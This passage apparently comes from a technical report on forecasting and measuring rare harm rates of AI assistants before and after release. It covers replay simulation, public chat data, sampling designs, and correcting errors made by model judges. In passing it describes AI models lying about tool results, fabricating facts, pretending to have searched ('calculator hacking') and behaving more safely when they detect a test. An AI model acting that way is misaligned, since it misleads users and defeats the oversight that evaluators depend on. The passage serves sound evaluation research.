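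### Replaying conversations with a new model

An operator wants to know a model's harm rate before release, when the model has no traffic yet. Williams and colleagues' method, deployment simulation, replays old conversations with the new model. They pick user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model, keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest. The candidate model then writes the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, labels the reply for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast. After the release, the team applies the same labelling procedure to real replies and compares the two rates. (A mistake that the grader makes both times stays hidden.)

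The unit is one reply, so the example's operator could not compare such a forecast directly with a limit on conversations.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or unsafe help with self-harm. The other nine included fabricating facts, lying about tool results and "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something.

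For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts of all 20 rates on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts, which the team could not have fitted to the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

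### How close the forecasts came

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error across releases was a factor of 1.5. If the forecast was 10 per 100,000 replies, an error of this size means a true rate of 15 or 6.7. Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much better than this and some much worse:

| Bad replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
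|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21.

A forecast that takes much less work is to assume that GPT-5.4 has the same rates as GPT-5.2. Deployment simulation scored better than this for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was not significantly better (p = 0.66). It was more useful for larger changes, with the smaller error for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

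Williams and colleagues also derived forecasts from Challenging Prompts. Deployment simulation scored better for 6 of the 9 kinds of disallowed content that both methods covered. The p-value was 0.047, but the team had corrected mistakes in the analysis after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat the result as confirmatory. The gap was wider for predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Over three releases, deployment simulation was right about 12 of 13 large changes, and Challenging Prompts was right about 7.

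These errors matter more than sampling error. Suppose an operator limits the rate to 0.1% of replies, replays 200,000 conversations and gets a forecast of 0.07%. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of 0.058% to 0.082%, which is below the limit. An error of a factor of 1.5 in either direction gives a range of 0.047% to 0.105%, which extends above the limit, and half of the study's errors were larger than that.

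To find the cause of the errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the model's real rates, but the replays often didn't, and this mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors. The team suspects the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the test replies and the software that serves users. They say they have since fixed this difference.

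Tools are harder to simulate, because web search results or a shared file may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. In an experiment with 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, a language model therefore imitated the tools. Another model was shown pairs of real and simulated sessions and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulator had little information. This rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had the original session, the code as it was at the time, records of past tool results and read-only network access.

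### Public conversations for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators usually can't obtain a developer's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested a public substitute, WildChat, which contains 1 million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to ChatGPT models and agreed to have their conversations published. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write a new final reply to each of about 100,000 conversations, then compared the rates of 19 behaviours in these replies with the rates in real traffic.

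The forecasts were informative but rough, and 95% were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. If an outside evaluator measured 0.05% on WildChat, the real rate could plausibly be from 0.005% to 0.5%, a range far too wide to test a limit of 0.1%. Williams and colleagues ran a version of the experiment with three models and found an average error of a factor of 2.44 for WildChat and 1.75 for recent private data.

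WildChat did worst on the six behaviours most connected with tools and long tasks, where errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Its conversations are mostly short. About two thirds of the sampled ones had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. But hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment behaviours only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, although forecasts of concealed uncertainty became much worse.

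Public conversations seem better for comparing models. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply contained any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in synthetic conversations, and the two methods ranked those models in nearly the same order. They caution that both rankings may mostly reflect general quality, and that GPT-5.4 may favour other OpenAI models. They could check WildChat's rates only against OpenAI's own traffic, so nobody knows how large the errors would be for another company's assistant.

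### Errors that a larger sample does not reduce

A larger sample narrows the confidence interval around whatever the test measures. If the model behaves differently in tests, the interval closes in on the wrong rate. Suppose an assistant has a harm rate of 0.2% in real use but only 0.02% when it detects a test, and that it detects 90% of tests. The measured rate will approach

$$0.1\times 0.2\%+0.9\times 0.02\%=0.038\%$$

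The assistant breaks its limit by a factor of two, yet 2 million test conversations would make it look safer than 2,000 would.

Evaluation awareness is the ability to tell tests from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each was a test. It classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, 5.1% of replayed ones, and 99% to 100% of those from conventional evaluations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions. Some of the real conversations it misclassified came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

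A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested otherwise, so the team also searched the models' reasoning for thoughts about oversight. These appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of replayed ones. They appeared in 62% of tests for scheming and 76% of tests for cheating on tasks, and a monitoring model judged that they often influenced what the model did in those tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was in a test.

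Replay removes many of these clues but may introduce another, because the old model wrote the earlier replies and the new model might detect that it didn't write them. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) examines this possibility with transcripts of misaligned actions. A model that can tell a planted history from its own could pass the test by objecting to the planted misconduct, yet still continue misconduct it had started itself.

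Users are another source of error, because they adapt to a new model. If it gives better medical advice, people may bring it harder medical questions, which old conversations do not contain. To measure such shifts, Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own users and from GPT-5.2's users. The rates from the two sets differed by a factor of at most about 2.5. But the two models were similar, and the team warns that the result may not hold for a model with very different abilities. Their replays also stop after one reply, so they do not capture how a user would respond to it. Simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments.

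Recent conversations help because they are closer than older ones to what users will ask next. The only real check is to compare the forecast with live traffic after release, and traffic can keep changing after that.

### A fixed set of questions or the population behind it

The uncertainty of the result depends on whether the claim covers only the sampled inputs or a wider population. This distinction is central to NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), in which Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call performance on a benchmark's own questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all similar questions "generalized accuracy".

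With *m* prompts and *k* outputs for each, the average label has the variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{V_b}{m}+\frac{V_w}{mk}$$

Here *V_b* is the variance of *p*(*c*) between prompts, and *V_w* is the average variance between outputs for the same prompt. If the claim covers only these *m* prompts, the first term drops out, because the prompts are not a random sample.

Suppose a safety benchmark has 200 prompts. A model gives a harmful answer half the time on 20 of them and never on the rest, so its average harm rate is 5%. Then *V_b* is 0.0225 and *V_w* is 0.025. With ten outputs per prompt, the standard error is 0.35 percentage points for the fixed set (a 95% interval of roughly 4.3% to 5.7%) and 1.12 points for the population (roughly 2.8% to 7.2%). Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without there being evidence that they differ on similar prompts.

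A common shortcut for estimating the standard error is to divide the standard deviation of the questions' results by the square root of the number of questions. NIST points out that this is valid for generalized accuracy, which covers the wider population of questions, but makes the interval too wide for benchmark accuracy, which covers only the fixed set. The fixed set is the right target when the questions themselves matter, as in Wang's example of a driving test whose questions are public. A harm rate usually concerns the population, but a benchmark's population is "questions like these", which may not resemble a month of user traffic.

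Keller and colleagues also propose estimating generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, the probability *p_q* of a correct answer to question *q* satisfies

$$\log\frac{p_q}{1-p_q}=\mu+b_q,\qquad b_q\sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

where *μ* is the language model's general level and *b_q* is how easy the question is. The statistical model learns the spread *σ* from the data and averages over it. With 22 language models and three benchmarks, this gave narrower intervals than simple averages did. The gain depends on the assumption that easiness follows a bell curve. That may be plausible for exam questions, but jailbreaks make it doubtful for harm.

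*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for data with more levels, such as questions within subjects. It estimates all levels together with Bayesian methods, which combine the data with assumptions stated beforehand. Each group's estimate moves towards the average of the others, and moves further if the group has little data. This partial pooling gives more stable estimates when an evaluation is so expensive that some groups have fewer than 20 results.

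In an example from Luettgau and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. The plain average is 78% because most of the questions were about reasoning. HiBayES estimates overall performance at about midway between the two subjects, and Luettgau and colleagues consider the plain average an overestimate. They are right if both subjects should count equally, but 78% is the better figure for users who send reasoning and coding tasks in the same proportions as the benchmark. They also argue that ordinary standard errors are too narrow, but they compare a single standard error with a 95% interval. For coding, an ordinary 95% interval runs from 44% to 50%, almost the same as HiBayES's 44% to 49%.

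Partial pooling can be risky in safety testing. Suppose testers find almost no harm in nine languages, but 2 harmful conversations out of 50 in a tenth language. Partial pooling will move the estimate for the tenth language towards those for the other nine, even if the assistant is more dangerous in that language.

### New prompts or repeated outputs

An evaluator who can afford *T* outputs in total has to divide them between new prompts and repeats. Since *m* = *T*/*k*, the variance becomes

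$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{kV_b+V_w}{T}$$

The variance is lowest at *k* = 1 if a new prompt takes no more resources than a repeat, as *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) notes for a formula of this form. In the benchmark example, ten outputs for each of 200 prompts are only as precise as one output for each of 380 prompts. With 200 prompts, even unlimited repeats could not reduce the standard error below 1.06 percentage points, whereas one output for each of 2,000 prompts would reduce it to 0.49.

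A repeat is at best as useful as a new prompt, and only when all prompts have the same chance of harm, which makes *V_b* zero. Using each prompt once is therefore never worse than repeating prompts.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared designs on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. At the same budget, asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as asking new questions until none were left and then varying their wording.

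If new prompts are expensive, for example because somebody has to remove private details, some repetition can pay off. When a new prompt costs *C_p* and each output costs *C_o*, the best number of outputs per prompt is about

$$k=\sqrt{\frac{C_p}{C_o}\cdot\frac{V_w}{V_b}}$$

If a prompt costs nine times as much as an output, this gives three outputs per prompt with the benchmark's variances. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate method to divide a fixed budget between tasks and repeats. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the method narrowed the confidence interval by a median of 30.6% compared with uniform random sampling. An evaluator would need about twice as many outputs to get the same improvement from sample size alone.

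Sampling several answers per question also helps when comparing two models on the same questions. Both models tend to do badly on the same questions, so much of the variation between questions cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Most of the remaining variation is often between answers to the same question. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, averaging several answers per question reduces the smallest detectable difference from 8 percentage points to between 2 and 4.

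Sending the same prompt repeatedly is the only way to measure how likely it is to produce a harmful response. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, sent about 225 safety prompts to four models up to 100 times each. The set contains five prompts for each risk category, regardless of how often users raise that category, so its average harm rate is not the harm rate of real traffic.

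### Several units from one user

Several conversations with the same user have the same effect as several outputs for the same prompt. If the evaluator samples clusters of *c* units, and two units in the same cluster have the correlation *r*, the design effect is

$$1+(c-1)r$$

Ten replies per user with *r* = 0.2 give a design effect of 2.8, so 2,000 replies from 200 users are only as informative as 714 independent replies. The formula is equivalent to the one for repeated outputs, with *r* = *V_b*/(*V_b* + *V_w*). In the benchmark example *r* is 0.47, so ten outputs per prompt give a design effect of 5.3, and 2,000 outputs are as informative as 380 independent ones, as before.

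MGSM is a benchmark of 250 maths problems, each in ten translations. In Miller's figures, accounting for the grouping of translations by problem made the standard error 1.88 times as large. Squaring this ratio gives a design effect of about 3.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 within groups.

For rare harms, *r* can be small even when a few users bear all the risk. For the earlier assistant whose harm all falls on 1,000 of its 100,000 users, the correlation is about 0.05, and sampling ten conversations per user gives a design effect of 1.4. For the assistant whose harm is spread evenly, the design effect is 1. The evaluator can estimate *r* from a pilot sample, but the estimate is unreliable when the pilot contains only one or two harmful conversations. Taking one conversation per user avoids the correlation, but the evaluator then has to give more weight to people who use the assistant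 more to keep the sample representative.

An interval that ignores clustering can be badly wrong when there are few clusters. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) proposes a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate, drawn from a distribution around the overall rate.

### Sampling risky traffic more heavily

With 2% risky traffic, a random sample of 2,000 of the assistant's conversations contains about 40 risky ones, although these account for four fifths of the harm. Stratified sampling divides the traffic into groups, or strata, and samples each separately. If stratum *h* has the share *W_h* of traffic and the harm rate *p_h*, the most precise allocation of a fixed total is

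$$n_h\propto W_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$$

This gives 0.02 × 0.14 = 0.0028 for risky traffic and 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098 for the rest. The evaluator should therefore take 22% of the sample, or 444 conversations, from the risky stratum and 1,556 from the ordinary one. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{(0.0028+0.0098)^2}{n}\approx\frac{0.000159}{n}$$

compared with 0.000498/*n* for a simple random sample. The stratified sample needs about a third as many conversations for the same precision, so 2,000 do the work of about 6,300. Merely fixing the proportions at 40 and 1,960 would save less than 2%. The evaluator has to guess the two rates beforehand, perhaps from last month's data. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

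Since the sample now contains too many risky conversations, the evaluator has to weight each stratum's rate by its share of real traffic:

$$\hat p=\sum_h W_h\frac{x_h}{n_h}$$

where *x_h* is the number of harmful conversations found in stratum *h*. Suppose 9 of the 444 risky conversations are harmful and none of the ordinary ones are. The estimate is 0.02 × 9/444, or 0.041%. Without the weights it would be 9/2,000, or 0.45%, more than four times the limit.

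Stratification helps less if the evaluator does not already expect ordinary traffic to be safe. Finding no harm in 1,556 ordinary conversations leaves a 95% upper bound of 0.19% on the harm rate in that stratum, which makes up 98% of traffic. To show that the overall rate is at most 0.1%, the evaluator would have to read thousands more ordinary conversations.

The evaluator must also use each subject's current share of traffic. If risky subjects have grown to 5% of traffic but the evaluator still uses 2%, the estimate will approach 0.05% while the true rate is 0.11%. The assistant would pass despite exceeding its limit, and a larger sample would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the error.

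A classifier can provide up-to-date shares without anyone judging whether conversations contain harm. Sorting 100,000 randomly chosen conversations into risky and ordinary gives the risky share to within about 0.1 percentage points. The classifier does not need to be accurate, as long as the evaluator uses it both to form the strata and to measure their shares. If it missed half of the risky conversations, those would count as part of the ordinary stratum. The estimate would remain unbiased, but the stratified sample would be only as precise as a random sample 1.4 times its size, instead of three times.

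## Deciding whether each output is harmful

Mistakes about whether a conversation contains harm bias the estimated harm rate because they change the count of harmful conversations. When harm is as rare as in the running example, a judge that is right 99.9% of the time can make an assistant that meets its limit appear to exceed it. A classifier that only sorts conversations into risky and ordinary subjects can make many mistakes without biasing the estimate.

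### From a definition to a label

The evaluator starts with a rubric, a written guide that turns the operator's definition of harm into questions a reader can answer about one conversation. OpenAI calls its guides taxonomies, and they describe sensitive conversations and the replies OpenAI does or doesn't want. A rubric also has to settle borderline cases. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a test of model judges, human raters scored outputs from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance with a harmful request). Scores of 3 and above counted as harmful, and a 3 meant the output gave some relevant information with significant caveats or gaps. Counting only scores of 4 and above would have lowered the harm rates without any change in the models.

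Human raters can apply the rubric themselves, or the evaluator can give it to a language model along with each conversation and ask for a verdict. At least two people should label some of the same outputs independently, to see whether the rubric is clear enough. The share of labels on which they agree is almost useless for rare harms. Suppose two raters read 20,000 conversations and flag 10 each, but only 5 of these are the same. They still agree on 99.95% of the conversations. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

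$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* is the agreement expected if both raters had placed their flags at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, and these two raters have a kappa of 0.5.

Experts also disagree. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. The evaluator therefore needs a rule for turning several opinions into one label, such as the majority vote of three raters, and should choose it before labelling starts. In the calculations below, a "harmful" conversation is one that this human procedure would label harmful.

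### Why false flags dominate

Sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that a judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it passes. If *p* is the true harm rate, the judge flags a share *q* of all outputs:

$$q=Se\cdot p+(1-Sp)(1-p)$$

where *Se* is sensitivity and *Sp* is specificity. Suppose the assistant's true rate is 0.05%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%:

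$$q=0.9\times 0.0005+0.001\times 0.9995\approx 0.00145$$

The judge flags 0.145% of conversations, so an assistant whose harm rate is half the 0.1% limit appears to exceed it. In a sample of 20,000, the judge would flag about 29 conversations, of which 9 would be harmful and 20 harmless. Even if the assistant never caused harm, the judge would flag 0.1% of its conversations, which is exactly the limit.

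Sensitivity affects the flagged rate much less than specificity does here. Lowering sensitivity from 90% to 80% reduces the flagged rate only to 0.140%, but lowering specificity from 99.9% to 99.8% raises it to 0.245%. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 is ill, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

### Correcting the flagged rate

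An evaluator who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can work backwards from the flagged rate. Collecting the terms with *p* gives

$$q=(Se+Sp-1)\,p+(1-Sp)$$

and solving for *p* gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and comes from research on the prevalence of diseases:

$$\hat p=\frac{q+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}$$

In the example, this is 0.00045/0.899, which recovers the true rate of 0.05%. The denominator is called Youden's *J*. If it is zero, the judge flags harmful and harmless outputs equally often, and *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the flagged rate then carries no information about the true rate.

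Lee, Zeng and colleagues applied the correction to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). They simulated a judge with error rates of 10% and 30%, using 1,000 judged outputs and 200 with human labels. Confidence intervals for the raw score almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

Their simulation covered true rates from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 percentage points, so it did not test a rate of 0.05%. At that rate, the correction is fragile because the numerator is a small difference between two larger numbers. If the evaluator believes specificity is 99.85% when it is 99.9%, the estimate is −0.006%. If they believe it is 99.95%, the estimate is 0.106%, which is just above the limit, so the assistant fails. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) presents a method for judges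 whose error rates are known only within bounds, but in this example, specificity bounds of 99.85% and 99.95% would be consistent with any harm rate from zero to just above the limit.

Epidemiologists have met the same problem. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, a letter about COVID-19 surveys, point out that the correction often gives negative estimates. They also object that it treats the accuracy of the test as known, when in practice researchers have to estimate it from data. To measure a specificity of 99.9% to within 0.01 percentage points with 95% confidence, the evaluator would need about

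$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times 0.001\times 0.999}{0.0001^2}\approx 380{,}000$$

harmless conversations with human labels. Anyone who could afford that many human readings would not need a model judge.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, include this uncertainty in a pass-or-fail test. They first convert the limit *L* on true harm into a limit on the flagged rate:

$$L'=(1-Sp)+(Se+Sp-1)\,L$$

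For the example's limit of 0.1%, this gives a threshold of 0.19%. The test then lowers the threshold to allow for random variation in the judged sample and in the estimates of the judge's error rates. Suppose the judge labels 20,000 conversations, and its error rates are estimated from 10,000 harmless and 50 harmful conversations labelled by humans. The threshold falls to 0.117%, so the good assistant, with its flagged rate of 0.145%, would usually fail. Even with unlimited judge labels, the threshold would rise only to 0.137%. Feng and colleagues used a limit of 25% in their simulations, and they warn that their approximations may be less precise when failures are rare.

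An evaluator could also ignore the judge and estimate the harm rate from the human-labelled conversations alone. By Lee and colleagues' formula, using a random sample of these conversations to calibrate the example's judge gives an estimate with 2.6 times the variance of one from the same human labels alone, even with unlimited judge labels. The judge would need a specificity of about 99.96% to match that lower variance. Lee and colleagues also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and none did better than human labels alone. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini did better than human labels alone.

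### How accurate model judges are

Several studies have compared model judges with human labels. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four models built to detect harmful outputs, using 50 harmful and 50 harmless examples. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on the safety of audio models, had annotators check its judge without seeing the judge's verdicts. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (Rahman, Imran and Damevski, 2026) tested Nemotron-3-Super, a large general model, on discussions between software developers.

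| Study | Human-labelled examples | Harmless ones flagged | Harmful ones missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiras and colleagues, four judges | 100 | 10% to 22% | 2% to 50% |
| *SARSteer*, one judge | 500 | 14% | 2% |
| Rahman and colleagues, Nemotron-3-Super | 898 | 0% | 50% |

None of these samples is large enough to establish a specificity of 99.9%. Nemotron flagged none of the 696 harmless discussions, but the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of false flags is 0.43%, more than four times the example's limit.

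False flags often outnumber misses. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of AI agents with memory, a human checked the verdicts of Claude Sonnet 3.5 and found 112 false flags and 2 misses in one set. *SARSteer*'s judge tended to flag safe answers because of their topic.

The worst results come from *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Of 6,642 outputs that one judge had flagged after attempts to provoke harm, human raters found only 22% harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, four other judges did only slightly better than guessing. But every output had already been flagged, so the sample lacked refusals that are easy to recognise as harmless. The study shows that judges are bad at separating true from false flags in attack data, but it does not measure their specificity on ordinary conversations.

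A judge's specificity depends on the traffic. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless conversations on risky subjects and 0.01% of other harmless conversations. If risky subjects make up 2% of traffic, its overall specificity is about 99.9%. If they grew to 5%, specificity would fall to about 99.7%, although the judge had not changed. An evaluator who uses the Rogan-Gladen correction therefore has to measure specificity on the target population, not on a benchmark.

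Judges' accuracy also depends on the type of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that models were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at recognising explicit harms such as violence. Judges can also give different labels when they assess the same text again. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), two Claude models labelled the same online comments twice with identical settings, and 2.4% of one model's labels and 2.5% of the other's changed. Changes in opposite directions partly cancel out in the total, but these percentages are large compared with a limit of 0.1%.

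### Having people check the flags

Two-phase review avoids having to know the judge's specificity. The judge labels every sampled output, and then humans read all the flagged outputs and a random sample of the unflagged ones. If humans confirm *x* flags among *N* outputs, and find *y* harmful outputs when they read *u* of the *U* unflagged ones, the estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\left(x+U\,\frac{y}{u}\right)$$

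In a sample of 20,000 conversations, humans would read about 29 flagged ones and confirm about 9, removing the 20 false flags from the count. The humans should not know which conversations the judge has flagged, since its verdict could influence theirs. For *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, a human labelled 1,200 security incidents in this way. The share of a classifier's labels that proved correct ranged from 13% to 93% across categories.

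Measuring missed harm takes far more work. If humans find nothing harmful in *u* unflagged conversations, the 95% upper bound on the rate of missed harm is about 3/*u*. To get a bound of 0.01%, they would have to read about 30,000 unflagged conversations, more than the whole sample of 20,000, and find no harm in any of them. They would probably find some, because a judge with 90% sensitivity misses one harmful conversation in 20,000 on average. At that rate, 30,000 unflagged conversations would be free of harm only 22% of the time.

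Two-phase review becomes more efficient when the judge labels many more conversations than humans can read. Suppose the goal is to show that the harm rate is at most 0.1%. The judge labels 200,000 conversations and flags 290, and humans confirm that 90 of those are harmful. The 97.5% upper bound on the rate of harm the judge catches is then 0.055%, which leaves about 0.045% for harm it misses. If humans also read about 8,300 random unflagged conversations and find no harm, they can conclude with 97.5% confidence that the rate of missed harm is below 0.045%. Together, the two bounds show with at least 95% confidence that the harm rate is at most 0.1%, and humans have read about 8,600 conversations in total. Without the judge, reading 8,600 random conversations would turn up about 4 harmful ones and give a 95% upper bound of 0.106%, which is slightly too high.

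Rahman and colleagues used a related design on more than 124,000 GitHub discussions. A small model labelled each one, and a second program picked out the labels most likely to be wrong, about 1.5% of the total, for humans to check. In tests on the 898 discussions with human labels, the program caught 69% of the model's errors and sent 9% of the discussions to humans. The other 31% would have stayed in the data, so the evaluator still needs the random sample of unflagged outputs to estimate how much harm the judge missed.

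Companies also routinely measure rare violations. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Manickavasagam, 2026) describes a system that has run daily for over a year on a content platform. The system samples risky and widely viewed content more heavily, reweights the results, and uses a model to label the samples according to the platform's policies. Staff check the model against a set of trusted labels. The platform keeps its rates confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the model's errors affect them.

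### Combining many judge labels with few human ones

Prediction-powered inference also uses a small human-labelled sample to correct a large judge-labelled one, but it needs no separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Humans and the judge both label a small random sample, and the judge alone labels a much larger one. The estimate is

$$\hat p=\bar y+\lambda\,(q_{\text{large}}-q_{\text{small}})$$

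where *ȳ* is the harm rate according to the humans, and *q* is the judge's flagged rate in each sample. The original method sets *λ* to 1. A later version, PPI++, chooses the *λ* that minimises the variance.

Suppose humans find 5 harmful conversations among 10,000, a rate of 0.05%. The judge flags 0.17% of the same conversations and 0.145% of a million others. The human-reviewed sample seems to contain slightly more suspicious conversations than usual, so the method lowers the estimate. With *λ* = 1, the estimate is 0.025%. With *λ* at about 0.31, the best value for this judge, it is 0.042%.

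The choice of *λ* strongly affects the variance of the estimate when harms are rare. With unlimited judge labels, the original method has about 2.1 times the variance of human labels alone, because most of the judge's flags are false and add noise. PPI++ has about 0.72 times the variance, so 10,000 human readings give as precise an estimate as about 13,900 would without the judge. This is useful, but the evaluator still needs thousands of human readings.

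*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more efficient than the Rogan-Gladen correction for yes-or-no labels. In experiments, Feng and colleagues also found that prediction-powered tests usually rejected fewer good models than their own test did. Better judges would increase the gain, but *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 matched human preferences between two answers only 68% of the time. The paper proposes filtering out predictions that are likely to be wrong.

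Prediction-powered inference requires the human-labelled sample to come from the same population as the large sample. Lee and colleagues show that its estimates are biased if the true rate differs between the two samples, for instance because the evaluator reused an old set with many harmful examples. The Rogan-Gladen correction is still valid then, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both samples. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) adds that most prediction-powered methods for AI evaluation assume a sampling plan that does not depend on earlier results. An evaluator who collects more human labels wherever the first ones looked worrying needs a different method.

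### Errors that are not random

A judge may make the same mistakes as the model it is testing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used language models to grade other models' answers to test questions. The judges overrated weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves. Some also inflated the scores of models from their own provider. If an assistant gives dangerous advice about a drug interaction because it learned a false claim from its training data, a judge that learned the same claim will pass the advice.

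Adding a second judge may not reveal the first judge's errors, because both may make the same ones. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), two different kinds of judge made many of the same mistakes. Rahman and colleagues used disagreement between two models to look for labelling errors. The models disagreed on 87 of 898 discussions, but this caught only 5% of the first model's errors. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges were sometimes almost unanimous but wrong. Having people read a random sample of unflagged outputs can reveal harms that all the judges miss, provided the readers recognise them.

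A judge's error rates can also differ between the models under test. Suppose an evaluator measured a judge's specificity as 99.9% on an old assistant and uses that figure for a new one. If the new assistant's style lowers the specificity to 99.85%, a true harm rate of 0.05% will be estimated as 0.106% after the Rogan-Gladen correction, and the new assistant will fail. Style alone can greatly change a judge's error rates. When Eiras and colleagues had a model rewrite outputs as stories, human raters still gave them the same labels, but the share of harmful outputs that one judge missed rose from 12% to 36%.

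*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured such differences on biology questions. With Gemma 4 as the judge, Youden's *J* was 0.18 for answers by Gemma 3 and 0.53 for answers by Qwen 2.5. Bias related to the judge's own model family can't fully explain the gap, because Mistral Large, a judge from another company, showed a similar one. Using one set of error rates for both models led to high confidence that the worse model was better. These judges graded correctness, not harm, but a harm judge could fail in the same way. Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each model before sharing a correction between them.

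The most basic error is to label outputs by something other than harm. Evaluators often count refusals, because they are easy to recognise. But OpenAI trains its models to give "safe completions", which may answer a risky question partly or in general terms, and a judge that treats every answer as a failure would count these as harmful. Counting refusals also misses harm that involves no forbidden request, such as when an assistant confirms a user's delusion. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns that even the formatting of refusals can distort a judge's scores.

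Human labels do not solve this problem if the rubric has the same problem. The raters for *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged whether a model complied with a harmful request, so instructions that would not work could still count as harmful. This is a reasonable test of whether safety training holds, but it can overstate the danger to the public. Two-phase review and prediction-powered inference would not correct this, because both would precisely estimate how often raters judge that the model complied, rather than how often its outputs are harmful.

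## How many samples a fixed test needs

In a fixed test, the evaluator decides in advance how many conversations to sample and how many harmful ones to allow, then labels the whole sample and gives one verdict. Stopping early, or adding conversations after a disappointing count, requires a sequential test. The sample size depends on the limit on the harm rate, how far below it a good assistant's rate is, and how much risk of each error the operator accepts. Unless stated otherwise, the calculations below assume correct labels and independent conversations. If the conversations depend on each other, the evaluator has to multiply the sample size by the design effect.

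### Requiring a clean sample

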